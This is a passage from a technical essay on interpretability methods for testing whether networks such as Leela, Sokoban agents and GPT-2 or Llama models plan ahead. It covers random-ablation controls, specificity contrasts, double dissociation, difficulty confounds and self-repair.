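| 122 | The third move lands on the square of the reply | None strongly |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None strongly |

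Patching L12H12 in set 112 had the largest effect of any head in any of the four sets, and L12H12 was less important in the other three. It is also more important when the line ends in checkmate. In longer lines, another head, L12H17, seems to matter more when the line doesn't end in checkmate.

### Specialised look-ahead or a pattern detector

These results may mean that Leela uses different components to look ahead in different kinds of position, and that L12H12 handles lines in which a player gives up a piece and a decisive move follows elsewhere. They could also mean that L12H12 detects a familiar tactical pattern on the current board and raises the score of the move that usually goes with it, without computing the moves that follow.

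A component that specialises in one tactic may still be looking ahead. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports that a very small part of the Go network Leela Zero is responsible for how it judges ladders. A ladder is a chase across the board in which almost every move is forced, and a stone in its path can change the outcome. A specialised component could follow the chase move by move or check for a stone on the right diagonal. Only the first would count as look-ahead here, but in both cases a few components would matter for one tactic.

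Some of Cruz's results favour specialised look-ahead. In longer lines, L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares when the arrangement begins at the third move instead of the first. In set 11223, it carries information from the fifth-move square to both the third-move and first-move squares. A detector that uses only the current board would have trouble here, because the second sacrifice may depend on a position that doesn't exist yet. In some sets, such as 12334, the head didn't behave as Cruz's hypothesis predicted. The third-move square also matters in set 123, where no single head stands out, so Leela probably has other ways of using information about future moves.

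Other results fit a detector better. Cruz built positions with two different mates, each with its own first move. L12H12 linked each mate's third-move square to its own first-move square, but it also linked squares across the two lines. A component that followed one line at a time should not connect the end of one mate to the start of another. These cross-line links are only mild evidence for a detector, because the mating positions were artificial and Cruz found no significant links of this kind in a separate set of puzzles with two good lines.

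The repetition at later moves seems to me the stronger evidence, because a simple detector doesn't explain it, whereas a look-ahead mechanism could occasionally make a faulty link. Still, Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way. The puzzle sets alone couldn't have settled this, because every puzzle in set 112 contains both the pattern and a follow-up that works.

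A better test would add positions that have the same pattern but where the follow-up fails, for instance because a distant bishop guards the mating square. The altered boards that Jenner and colleagues made for activation patching are a good starting point. An independent engine would have to confirm that the original winning move fails on them, since otherwise the label would depend on Leela's own evaluation.

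### Circular labels

Using Leela's output to sort test cases is a mild form of a more general problem, which is that the sorting depends on the network being tested. Some dependence is unavoidable, because a network can't lose an ability on puzzles it never solved. The 50% condition in the chess filter only selects puzzles the network can solve, and it does little harm if the researcher applies it to both sets of cases. Labels based on extra thinking time depend more heavily on the network's own behavior. A researcher can reduce this dependence by taking the labels from separately trained copies. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five copies of their Sokoban network from different random starting points, so four could supply the labels and the fifth could be ablated.

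Labels based on intervening in the network are more troublesome. For example, Sandmann and colleagues' criterion for the presence of look-ahead depends on patching the same square whose link they then cut. Their result held without this criterion, but a study that relied on such labels throughout could go wrong in two ways.

Some puzzles are fragile. Suppose that any disturbance lowers the log odds by 1.0 on half of the puzzles and by 0.2 on the other half. Patching will label the fragile half as needing look-ahead. Ablating an unrelated component will then lower the log odds by 0.8 more on the "look-ahead" puzzles. Random control ablations can expose this error because they will produce the same 0.8 difference.

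Controls can't reveal the second error, which is one of interpretation. If "needs look-ahead" means that the third-move square matters, then finding that a link from that square matters mostly repeats the definition, even if ablating the link has a larger effect than every control ablation.

### A set of Sokoban levels with independent labels

Both errors are easier to avoid in Sokoban, because a program can check whether a level is still solvable after a given push. In the small layout below, `#` is a wall, `$` a box, `.` a target and `@` the player.

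```
#######
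##    #
#. $@ #
# #####
#     #
# $ . #
#######
```

The nearest box is two pushes from a target on the left. Pushing it there first makes the level unsolvable, because the box gets stuck in the corner and blocks the only way into the lower room. The player has to walk round it to the lower room, push the box there onto its target, and then come back to push the first box onto the left target.

Two small changes produce comparison levels that need no look-ahead.

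| Version | Change | Pushing the upper box left at once | Greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | None | Seals off the lower room | Fails |
| Open | A gap in the right-hand end of the dividing wall | Harmless, because the player can use the gap | Succeeds |
| Reversed | The upper target moves to the right-hand end of its row | Fatal, and takes the box away from its nearest target | Succeeds |

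The greedy player here always pushes the nearest box towards the nearest free target. The blocked and open versions differ by one square of wall, and the later trip to the lower room affects the first push only in the blocked version. The open version is also easier, since either order works. The reversed version controls for this by including a fatal first push that the network can reject without planning for the lower room. A damaged network that just pushes the nearest box forward would fail both the reversed and blocked versions.

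To turn this into a test, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Generate many layouts of this kind, varying the shape of the rooms and the distance to the second box. Pad each to 10 squares by 10 and add two boxes beside their targets, so that the levels match the size and number of boxes in training.
2. Use an exhaustive solver to check that every version is solvable and which first pushes are fatal.
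3. Run the greedy player, and keep a layout only if it fails the blocked version and solves the other two.
4. Run the intact network, and keep only layouts in which it solves all three versions.
5. Fix the list, and only then ablate anything.

The solver and the greedy player assign the labels, and neither contains a trained network. The network is used only to check that it can solve the levels, and it must do so equally well for every version. The solver needs modest compute. Taufeeque and colleagues report that A\* takes between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor, and they have published its solutions for the standard levels.

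The labels would still depend on what the greedy player knows. A network could have learned not to block a passage while a box remains on the other side, and it would then solve the blocked version without looking ahead. Varying the layouts makes it less likely that one simple rule will solve them all. The researcher could also start from ordinary levels in which the greedy first push is fatal and look for a single wall whose removal makes it harmless. These pairs would look more like the network's training levels and contain many kinds of trap, including ones that nobody thought to design.

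## Testing whether the loss is selective

Once the puzzles have labels, a researcher can test the same ablated network on both sets and compare the drops in accuracy. Suppose a network solves 95% of the puzzles that need no look-ahead and 80% of the puzzles that do. Ablating the suspected planning component lowers these scores to 93% and 50%. Ablating randomly chosen parts of the network of the same total size lowers them to 92% and 74% on average.

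### The specificity contrast

The specificity contrast is the loss on cases that need look-ahead minus the loss on cases that don't. For an ablated set of components S,

C(S) = L_need(S) − L_other(S)

| Ablation | Puzzles that need no look-ahead | Puzzles that need it | Contrast in points | Contrast in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | | |
| Target | 93% | 50% | 30 − 2 = 28 | 1.39 − 0.36 = 1.03 |
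| Random (average) | 92% | 74% | 6 − 3 = 3 | 0.34 − 0.50 = −0.16 |

The target's contrast is 25 points larger than the average for random sets. As with plain losses, the average isn't enough, so the researcher has to calculate C for every random set and count how many of these values equal or exceed the target's.

The last column repeats the calculation in log odds, with p as the share of puzzles solved. On this scale the random ablations harmed the easy puzzles slightly more, so their small contrast changes sign. The target's contrast stays large. If the network gives a probability for every move, averaging each puzzle's log-odds loss is better, because a solve rate doesn't measure how confident the network was.

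A contrast needs more test cases than a plain loss, because it subtracts one noisy figure from another. If the two losses have independent standard errors of 3 points each, the contrast has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The contrast also varies more between random sets. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, the middle 90% of random sets spanned 0.146 nats for the loss on the copying task and 0.293 nats for the contrast between copying and arithmetic.

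### How difficulty imitates selectivity

Puzzles that need look-ahead are usually harder, and the same loss in log odds can lower the score on hard puzzles by more percentage points than on easy ones. If an ablation lowers the log odds by 2 on every puzzle, a score of 95% on the easy puzzles falls to 72%, and a score of 80% on the hard ones falls to 35%. The losses are 23 and 45 points, so the contrast is 22 points even though the ablation wasn't selective.

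The same small loss in log odds lowers the probability more on harder puzzles because the curve that turns log odds into probabilities is steepest at 50% and flattens towards both ends. A small loss of d in log odds lowers a probability p by about p(1 − p)d. That is 0.16d for the harder puzzles, at 80%, and 0.0475d for the easier ones, at 95%, so the harder puzzles lose more than three times as much.

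Random controls of the same size don't solve the problem, since they usually do less damage than the target. If a random ablation lowers the log odds by 0.3 on every puzzle, its contrast is just under 4 points. The target's contrast in the last example would then be 18 points larger than that of its controls, only because ablating the target did more of the same general damage.

### Correcting for difficulty

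The easiest remedy is to calculate the contrast in log odds, which gives exactly zero when the damage lowers the log odds by the same amount on every puzzle. But damage may not be uniform in this way. Suppose the ablation halves every score the network gives to a move. If two moves share nearly all the probability, this halves the log odds of the right one. Its probability falls from 95% to 81% in the easy group and from 80% to 67% in the hard group, so both lose 13 to 14 points. In log odds, however, the easy group loses 1.47 and the hard group 0.69. The contrast (hard minus easy) is −0.78, which would hide any modest selective deficit. A contrast that is clearly positive in both probability and log odds is therefore reassuring.

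Another remedy is to compare puzzles on which the intact network does equally well. The researcher has to match them one by one, because two groups with the same average can respond differently to the same damage. Suppose the network gives the right move a probability of 80% on every puzzle that needs look-ahead. On the other puzzles it gives 99% half the time and 61% the other half, which also averages 80%. If ablation lowers the log odds of the right move by 2 on every puzzle, the average falls to 35% in the first group and 55% in the second, a 20-point gap that wrongly suggests a selective loss of look-ahead.

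Close matching can also introduce a confound, because a puzzle that needs no look-ahead but is still hard for a strong network is likely to be unusual in some way. If it depends on a rare pattern, for example, the test compares look-ahead with the recall of rare patterns. Designed pairs, like the blocked and open Sokoban levels, reduce this problem because the levels in each pair are so similar.

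A third remedy is to measure what general damage does to both scores. The researcher ablates larger and larger random sets and plots one score against the other. If general damage took the same amount of log odds from every puzzle, the results would look like this:

| General loss in log odds | Puzzles that need no look-ahead | Puzzles that need it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 71% |
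| 1 | 87% | 60% |
| 2 | 72% | 35% |

The target ablation left the easy puzzles at 93%. On this curve, general damage that leaves the easy puzzles at 93% leaves the harder ones at about 74%. The target ablation left the harder ones at 50%, about 24 points lower. This method seems the best of the three because the curve comes from measurements and doesn't require assuming a scale on which damage is uniform.

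The comparison with random sets works less well if different kinds of damage produce different curves. Random sets from the early layers may hurt easy puzzles more than sets from the late layers do, so the plot should show every random set instead of a single line. Large random sets will also start to include any components responsible for look-ahead, which lowers the curve and makes a real deficit look smaller.

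### Double dissociation

Psychologists met the same confound when studying brain damage. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes an early example from Karl Lashley's 1930 work on rats. Rats that lost more than 15% of their cortex, from any part of it, became much worse at running a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler maze without trouble after losing as much as half. A researcher who destroyed one region and then tested both mazes might easily have mistaken it for a region specialised for complex mazes.

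Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs people's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This might mean only that sight is more vulnerable to damage. To rule that out, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed in 1955 looking for a second group of patients, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble telling things apart by touch but not by sight. He called the two patterns together a double dissociation.

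The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice discussed the problem in 1988 under the name "resource artefact". Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, explain it with the example of running and walking. Many people can walk but hardly run, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs, and nobody has the opposite problem.

Suppose that both scores depend on a single resource r, such as the amount of undamaged capacity. Let f(r) be the score on hard cases and g(r) the score on easy ones, and suppose that neither score ever falls when r rises. If ablation A leaves a lower hard score than ablation B, then f(r_A) < f(r_B), so r_A < r_B and therefore g(r_A) ≤ g(r_B). If A nevertheless leaves a higher easy score than B, a single resource can't explain the results, however much harder one set of cases is and whatever scale the researcher uses.

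The hypothetical network's results already have this form. Ablating the target left a lower score than ablating the random sets on the hard puzzles, which need look-ahead (50% against 74%), and a higher score on the easy ones, which don't (93% against 92%). But the one-point gap on the easy puzzles could be chance, because a score of 93% on 400 puzzles has a standard error of 1.3 points. An ablation that greatly lowered the score on the easy puzzles and only slightly lowered it on the hard ones would be far more convincing.

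Bair and colleagues separately report two results for Llama 3.1 8B that illustrate the pattern, one from ablating five heads chosen for their effect on mathematical word problems and the other from ablating a single head in the first layer. HellaSwag is a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage.

| Heads ablated | Plain arithmetic | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 79.3% |
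| Five heads chosen on word problems | 25.1% | 78.5% |
| One first-layer head (L0H31) | 82.7% | 46.9% |

If arithmetic were merely the more fragile skill, ablating the first-layer head should have hurt arithmetic performance at least as much as HellaSwag performance. Neither task tests look-ahead, but the example shows that large double dissociations occur in language models.

It may be impossible to find an ablation that impairs the easier cases but spares look-ahead if look-ahead needs everything the easier cases need, plus something more. Davies describes a model of human memory with this structure. In that model, information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, so any injury that impairs short-term memory also impairs long-term memory. Similarly, a chess network that can't read the board will fail easy and hard puzzles alike.

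The comparison cases need to require a skill that the look-ahead cases don't. In chess, the comparison cases might be quiet positions where the best move depends on the pawn structure, and the look-ahead cases might be forced mates. If the comparison cases require no extra skill, failing to find an ablation that harms them more than the look-ahead cases isn't evidence against look-ahead.

Psychologists have also disagreed about how much a double dissociation proves. Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" required one, but Lawrence Weiskrantz, in an early commentary, pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow logically. Chater and Ganis built a counterexample, a circuit of seven logic gates that could either repeat each letter it received or hold on to one letter and ignore the rest. They damaged it in every way they considered possible. Five kinds of damage destroyed only repeating, nine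 destroyed only holding, and 16 destroyed both.

The circuit uses the same parts for repeating and holding, although a neuropsychologist would probably infer that each task has its own part. The inference fails because different faults in shared parts can produce different symptoms, and the damage doesn't just remove more or less of one resource. Chater and Ganis compare this with blisters on the hand, which can stop someone throwing a javelin or climbing a rope, depending on where the blisters are.

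Davies argues that a double dissociation, like other scientific evidence, supports whichever explanation best accounts for it. That seems a fair way to treat it in networks too. It is strong evidence against general weakening, which researchers have to rule out to show that a deficit is selective, but weaker evidence that part of the network is used only for look-ahead. The researcher should use the same replacement value for both ablations, since otherwise the two patterns might reflect two kinds of disruption. Network researchers have the advantage of knowing exactly what they have disabled.

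### Planning deficits in people, MuZero and rats

Studies of brain damage show that poor performance on hard planning problems can have a narrower cause than an inability to plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, solve fewer of the complex problems, which looks like a loss of planning.

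Goel and Grafman questioned this in a 1995 paper asking whether the frontal lobes are involved in "planning". According to the summary in *Uncovering brain-wide planning strategies with deep RL* (Andrews, Garibbo and colleagues, 2025), the patients performed about as well as healthy people on the problems they solved, but they solved fewer complex ones. The suggested reason is that complex problems bring the goal and a subgoal into conflict. For instance, a player may have to move a disc away from its final place to free another. Someone who can't make themselves do this would fail no matter how far ahead they could see.

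McKinlay (2008) separated two sources of difficulty in the Tower of London, a planning puzzle. Patients with Parkinson's disease did worse when the order of the subgoals was ambiguous, but not when the solution required a deeper search. If the study had sorted the problems only as "easy" and "hard", it could have reported a general planning deficit.

Andrews and colleagues tried to reproduce the human results in MuZero, a DeepMind system that combines several neural networks with an explicit search program. They reset one network at a time to random weights, which is cruder than an ablation but has a similar purpose. When they reset the value network, which estimates how good a position is, MuZero did about as well as before on problems close to or moderately far from the goal, but made about ten times as many errors on the farthest problems. Resetting the policy network, which suggests moves,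 made performance more than ten times worse at every distance.

The value network's result looks like a selective deficit, but the farthest problems are also the hardest, and the experiment did not control for difficulty. MuZero still had its search program and the network that predicts what each move will do, so it could look ahead but could no longer evaluate the outcomes. With many more simulated moves, it could recover its earlier performance.

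A task for rats deals with difficulty more directly. Miller, Botvinick and Brody used it in 2017, and a later paper, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, describes it. The rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice opens the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and the other choice does the reverse. One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable times.

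Suppose a rat makes the choice that usually opens the left port, but this time the right port opens and gives water. A rat that simply repeats rewarded choices will make the same choice again. A rat that plans will switch, because the other choice is more likely to open the right port.

| What just happened | A rat that repeats rewarded choices | A rat that plans |
|---|---|---|
| Usual port opened, water | Repeats | Repeats |
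| Usual port opened, no water | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual port opened, water | Repeats | Switches |
| Unusual port opened, no water | Switches | Repeats |

Planning appears as a difference between the upper and lower halves of the table. The rat makes the same movements for the same reward in both halves, so a drowsy or clumsy rat should get worse in all four cases. The researchers can fit a model to estimate how much each strategy contributes to the rat's choices.

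Miller and colleagues temporarily silenced parts of rats' brains with the drug muscimol. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, silencing either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex reduced the rats' use of planning. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* describes the hippocampal effect as selective.

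Even so, the rats may have lost something that planning relies on. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* proposes that planning and map-like spatial memory use the same hippocampal structures. It draws on a study in which healthy people who planned more in a similar task also relied more on boundaries to remember locations, and differences in IQ didn't explain the link. The correlation was weaker in patients with hippocampal damage. The later rat study concluded that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice. A rat that fails to update its estimate of which port is better will plan badly, even if it can still work out which choice leads where.

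The test also works only if the intact subject plans. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* compared 30 patients who had damage low in the middle of the prefrontal cortex with 19 patients who had damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people. The first group searched less deeply in a game of Four-in-a-Row. On the human version of the two-step task, the location of the damage made no difference, but no group, not even the healthy one, showed any sign of planning, so the result can't show that the patients could still make simple plans.

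### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models an article task whose cases fall naturally into two groups, because a model that hasn't anticipated the noun can still get "a" right by default, but not "an".

For each prompt, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active on the last word, "is", and related to the expected noun. A feature counted as related if it directly promoted the noun, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero on prompts that the model had got right. The probability of the correct article fell on "an" prompts but hardly changed on "a" prompts. Both groups had roughly the same number of such features, so the size of the ablation doesn't explain the difference.

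For the random baseline, reported in an appendix, the researchers zeroed the same number of features as each prompt had for the planned noun, but chose them at random from all the other features active on the same word. This sometimes did harm, but the effect was never large. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the random features matched the planned-noun features only in number and position, not in how strongly they were active.

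The confound is that "an" is also the rarer answer, correct for only 105 of the 458 nouns in the dataset. An ablation that made the model favour "a" more strongly for every noun would also make it worse at "an" without making it worse at "a". The table uses invented numbers to show how similar the effects of the two explanations can look. It gives the log odds of "an" against "a", with the probability of the correct article in brackets.

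| | "An" prompts | "A" prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +2 (88%) | −4 (98.2%) | 6 |
| Stronger preference for "a" | −1 (27%) | −7 (99.9%) | 6 |
| Lost information about the noun | −1 (27%) | −4 (98.2%) | 3 |

The gap measures how much the noun affects the choice of article. A general preference for "a" leaves the gap unchanged, while losing information about the noun shrinks it. The probabilities barely distinguish these two effects, because the probability of "a" was already close to 100%. Hanna and Ameisen report changes in the probability of the correct article, so their main result fits either explanation.

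Some of their other experiments used prompts where a model had wrongly preferred "a". Multiplying the features for the planned noun by five greatly increased the probability of "an", but multiplying random features did not. Damage doesn't normally improve performance, so the planned-noun features must contribute to the right answer.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the choice between "is" and "are", with prompts about animals that leave a group. The interventions affected only "is". Rarity could still explain this, even though "is" is the more common word in English. In this dataset "is" was correct only when one animal remained (8 of the 36 possible subtractions), and "are" is the natural guess after a sentence about several dogs. The "is" prompts also had more features for the planned number, so the ablations were larger there.

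Spanish should have been a cleaner test, because 223 of the nouns took "el" and 188 took "la". The interventions had little effect on either. But the models had few features for the planned noun in Spanish, and none of them got more than 60% of the "la" prompts right, so there was little planning to disrupt.

An experiment in Chinese gives better evidence against the rarity explanation. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "head" in "four head of cattle". In ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the expected noun and boosted those for a noun from another sentence. The model switched to the intended measure word in at most 52.2% of cases, and the success rate rose with model size. A model that had fallen back on a common default would rarely produce the right measure word for a different noun. But the set of sentences is small, and the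 experiment edits features instead of ablating them.

Together, these results make planning a more likely explanation than rarity alone. A more direct test would make "an" the model's default instead of "a". Hanna and Ameisen already put one example sentence before each prompt. A researcher could use several, all ending in nouns that take "an", until the model leans towards "an". Predicting "a" would then require anticipating the noun, so ablating the noun's features should harm predictions of "a" instead.

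### Heads that beat random heads but fail the contrast

Ablating Huang's five copying heads in GPT-2 small hurt copying more than ablating any random set did, but it also hurt arithmetic. The average loss was 0.412 nats on copying and 0.273 on arithmetic, so the contrast between them was 0.139. The contrast averaged 0.011 across the 1,000 random sets, and 77 of those sets had a contrast at least as large as that of the selected heads (p = 0.078).

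Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run, with 500 examples per task instead of 200. Ablating the selected heads again hurt copying more than ablating their controls, but the contrast shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The larger run therefore weakened the evidence that these heads are specific to copying. In the first run, about two thirds of the damage appeared on a task unrelated to copying.

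In DistilGPT2, the same procedure gave a contrast of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Ablating the selected heads raised the loss on arithmetic by only about 0.09 nats. The procedure can therefore find heads with a specific effect when a model has them.

The choice of scale may matter in GPT-2 small, because log probability understates losses on the copying task, where the model gave the correct answer a fairly high probability. In log odds, the copying loss becomes roughly 0.64 while the arithmetic loss hardly changes, which would raise the contrast to about 0.37. The random sets' contrasts would change too, so the p-value could rise or fall.

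Arithmetic is also a poor comparison task for a model that got none of the sums right. The loss on arithmetic probably reflects damage to something more general, such as the expectation that a number comes next. Huang tried no other comparison tasks. A study of look-ahead should use several tasks that the intact network can do.

### When the network has lost a simpler skill

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Bair and colleagues selected their five maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B using GSM8K, the set of school maths problems mentioned earlier. These problems usually take several steps to solve, so a researcher might suspect that the heads help the model work out a sequence of steps. Ablating the heads lowered the model's score by 40.6 points on GSM8K but only 1.0 point on general tests. Difficulty doesn't easily explain this gap, since the intact model scored lower on the general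 tests (72% on average) than on GSM8K (78.5%).

But the same ablation lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points. The contrast with arithmetic is −19.6 points, or about −1.1 in log odds. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6 points on average and left arithmetic almost unchanged, so general damage doesn't explain the losses. The model had mainly lost the ability to calculate, which word problems also require.

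An earlier study of simple sums supports this. It had already found two of the heads that Bair and colleagues identified, one of which tended to attend to the first number and the other to the second. Ablating just these two heads was enough to produce most of the loss on the word problems.

This lost skill was easy to recognise because accuracy fell more on plain arithmetic than on the word problems. In other cases the damage can look selective because a long problem may use the same skill several times. If a problem requires four calculations, each correct 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the network solves 0.95⁴, or 81%, of such problems. If an ablation lowers the accuracy of each calculation to 80%, the network solves only 0.80⁴, or 41%. Accuracy falls by 15 points on single calculations and by 40 on the longer problems, although the network is no worse at putting steps together.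 In log odds the two drops differ by only about 0.3, so changing the scale removes most, but not all, of the apparent selectivity in this example.

The smallest model in the study, Llama 3.2 1B, gave a different result. Ablating the heads chosen on GSM8K lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 32.9% to 10.1%, but its accuracy on plain arithmetic fell only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so a lost ability to calculate can't explain the GSM8K drop. The heads may help the model read the problem, keep track of the steps or do something else that plain arithmetic doesn't require. Testing each possibility would require a separate comparison task.

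A chess researcher who has ablated the knight heads in Leela would also want puzzles in which the right move depends on what a knight attacks in the current position. Ideally, these would require the network to check as many knight moves as the look-ahead puzzles do. If performance falls equally on both sets, the network has probably lost its knowledge of how knights move, and that loss would be enough to explain the result.

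## When the score misreports what happened to look-ahead

Random controls and specificity contrasts both rely on the network's score, which can mislead in two ways. The score can stay high after an ablation removes a component that look-ahead uses, because other components compensate. It can also fall while the network still looks ahead, because the result of the look-ahead no longer reaches the output.

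### Redundancy and self-repair

As noted earlier, ablating either of two components that can do the same job may do no harm. Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Suppose that components A and B are together worth 10 points of accuracy:

| How A and B combine | Loss from ablating A | Loss from ablating both | Gain from then restoring only A |
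|---|---|---|---|
| AND: the network needs both | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| ADDER: their contributions add up | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Chen tells these cases apart by both disabling components and restoring them. If ablating A doesn't lower the score, but restoring A alone brings it back fully, then A works and another part of the network can do the same job.

In self-repair, an ablation changes the input to other components, and they change their output in response during the same forward pass. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Later components take this total as input, and the network computes its final scores from it. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the right answer's score through the total, excluding its influence on later components.

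In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct effects with actual losses in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warned that a component can be important even if ablating it has little effect, and that ablating the more important components may have the least effect.

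In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. They measure self-repair as the gap between a head's direct effect on the right word's score and the actual drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied so much from word to word that they doubted there was a single mechanism.

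Part of it comes from normalization. Before computing its scores, the network divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the division magnifies whatever remains. If the size is S before the ablation and S′ after it, and nothing else responds,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the old score is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change of scale hides more than half of the loss. But it multiplies every word's score by the same factor, so it can't put the right word back in first place.

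The score can also fall by less than the ablated component contributed, because later components were cancelling part of that contribution. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right word's score and a later neuron reacts to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts the 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism explains most apparent self-repair. Four language models judged whether statements were true, and in each model one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in these core neurons by degrees and measured the contributions of 81 later units. A backup that switched on when the core failed would contribute a constant amount until some threshold and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a roughly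 straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core has its normal value, 0 when its value no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite statement. The slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 units. It was negative in 52 of these, so they contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights. The relationship existed before the ablation, and normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words like "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

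The λ scale also shows how much the replacement value matters. If a component has the value 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, holding it at 5 removes the distinction. Setting it to zero instead gives λ = −5, five times as far towards "false" as a real false statement. The counterweights then respond to a strong signal for "false", although the researcher meant to remove the signal.

After an ablation, the score can stay up because a second set of planning components compensates or because components that normally counteract the output do so less. Only the first kind of compensation preserves the plan.

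### Finding the components that compensate

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an idle part. Ablating either one alone does nothing. Their solution is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the original target:

growth = effect of ablating the candidate with the target removed − effect with the target present

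Gong and colleagues tested this on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified three heads that supply the name and eight backups. Removing the three heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When heads were ranked by how much their contribution grew, a documented backup came above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the figure was about 40%, no better than chance.

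After removing the three main heads, they also froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run. This removes the backups' response to the ablation but keeps their ordinary contribution. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.57, so the response had been supporting the answer.

The backups' contribution rose gradually as the researchers removed more of the main heads, which fits backups that gradually offset the loss at least as well as backups that switch on. In tests on several other mechanisms, growth in contribution correlated only weakly with measured repair (0.12 on average), so the method will probably miss some backups in a chess network.

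### Cutting two links at once in Leela

L13H3 partly backs up L12H12, the head that links the third-move square to the first-move square. Sandmann and colleagues cut this link in both heads on the 2,068 puzzles described earlier and checked whether the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer.

| Links cut | Correct move lost first place | Log odds fell by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
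| Target link in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| Target links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Most-attended other link in each head | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The second cut displaced the correct move in about 300 more puzzles. Someone who cut only L12H12 would have counted these as puzzles where the move didn't depend on the information passing between the two squares.

The joint figure alone doesn't show that L13H3 compensates for L12H12, because cutting two links that contributed independently would also displace more moves than cutting either alone. L13H3 isn't a dormant spare, since cutting only its link already does outsized damage. To measure any compensation, a researcher could freeze L13H3 at its values from the intact network while cutting L12H12.

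Sandmann and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds on how often the network needs look-ahead to find the move, because the information can reach the first-move square by other routes. Cutting the corresponding link in a third head, L12H17, also does outsized damage on its own, and the joint ablation left that link in place. As with the single cut, the excess over the control is the better measure, and it gives a lower bound of 36.9% of these puzzles, assuming that the links carry look-ahead and not a memorised pattern.

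A joint ablation needs new controls because disabling more components does more general damage. Here the control also cuts two links, one in each head. Cutting both control links displaced the correct move only slightly more often than cutting one (7.5% against 5.8%), so general damage explains little of the increase from 29.9% to 44.4%.

A random partner of the same size isn't a fair comparison if the researcher searched for the partner that did the most extra damage. The chosen partner would probably do more damage than a random one even if it had nothing to do with look-ahead. The researcher should therefore start from random sets as large as the original target, search for their most damaging partners by the same rule, and compare all the pairs on cases not used in the searches.

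### Forgotten puzzles

The 2,068 puzzles come from the set of 8,648 that Leela solves at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call them forgotten puzzles. To find the move the network preferred at each layer, they zeroed the output of every later attention and feed-forward block, kept the normalization steps, and passed the result to the policy output. The resulting moves were sensible. In a tournament between the layers, the Elo rating rose from 351 at the input to 1670 at the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network.

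In one forgotten puzzle, a queen sacrifice forces checkmate. The sacrifice has a probability of 62% at layer 12 and 54% at layer 13, but only 29% in the final output, where a losing capture gets 64%.

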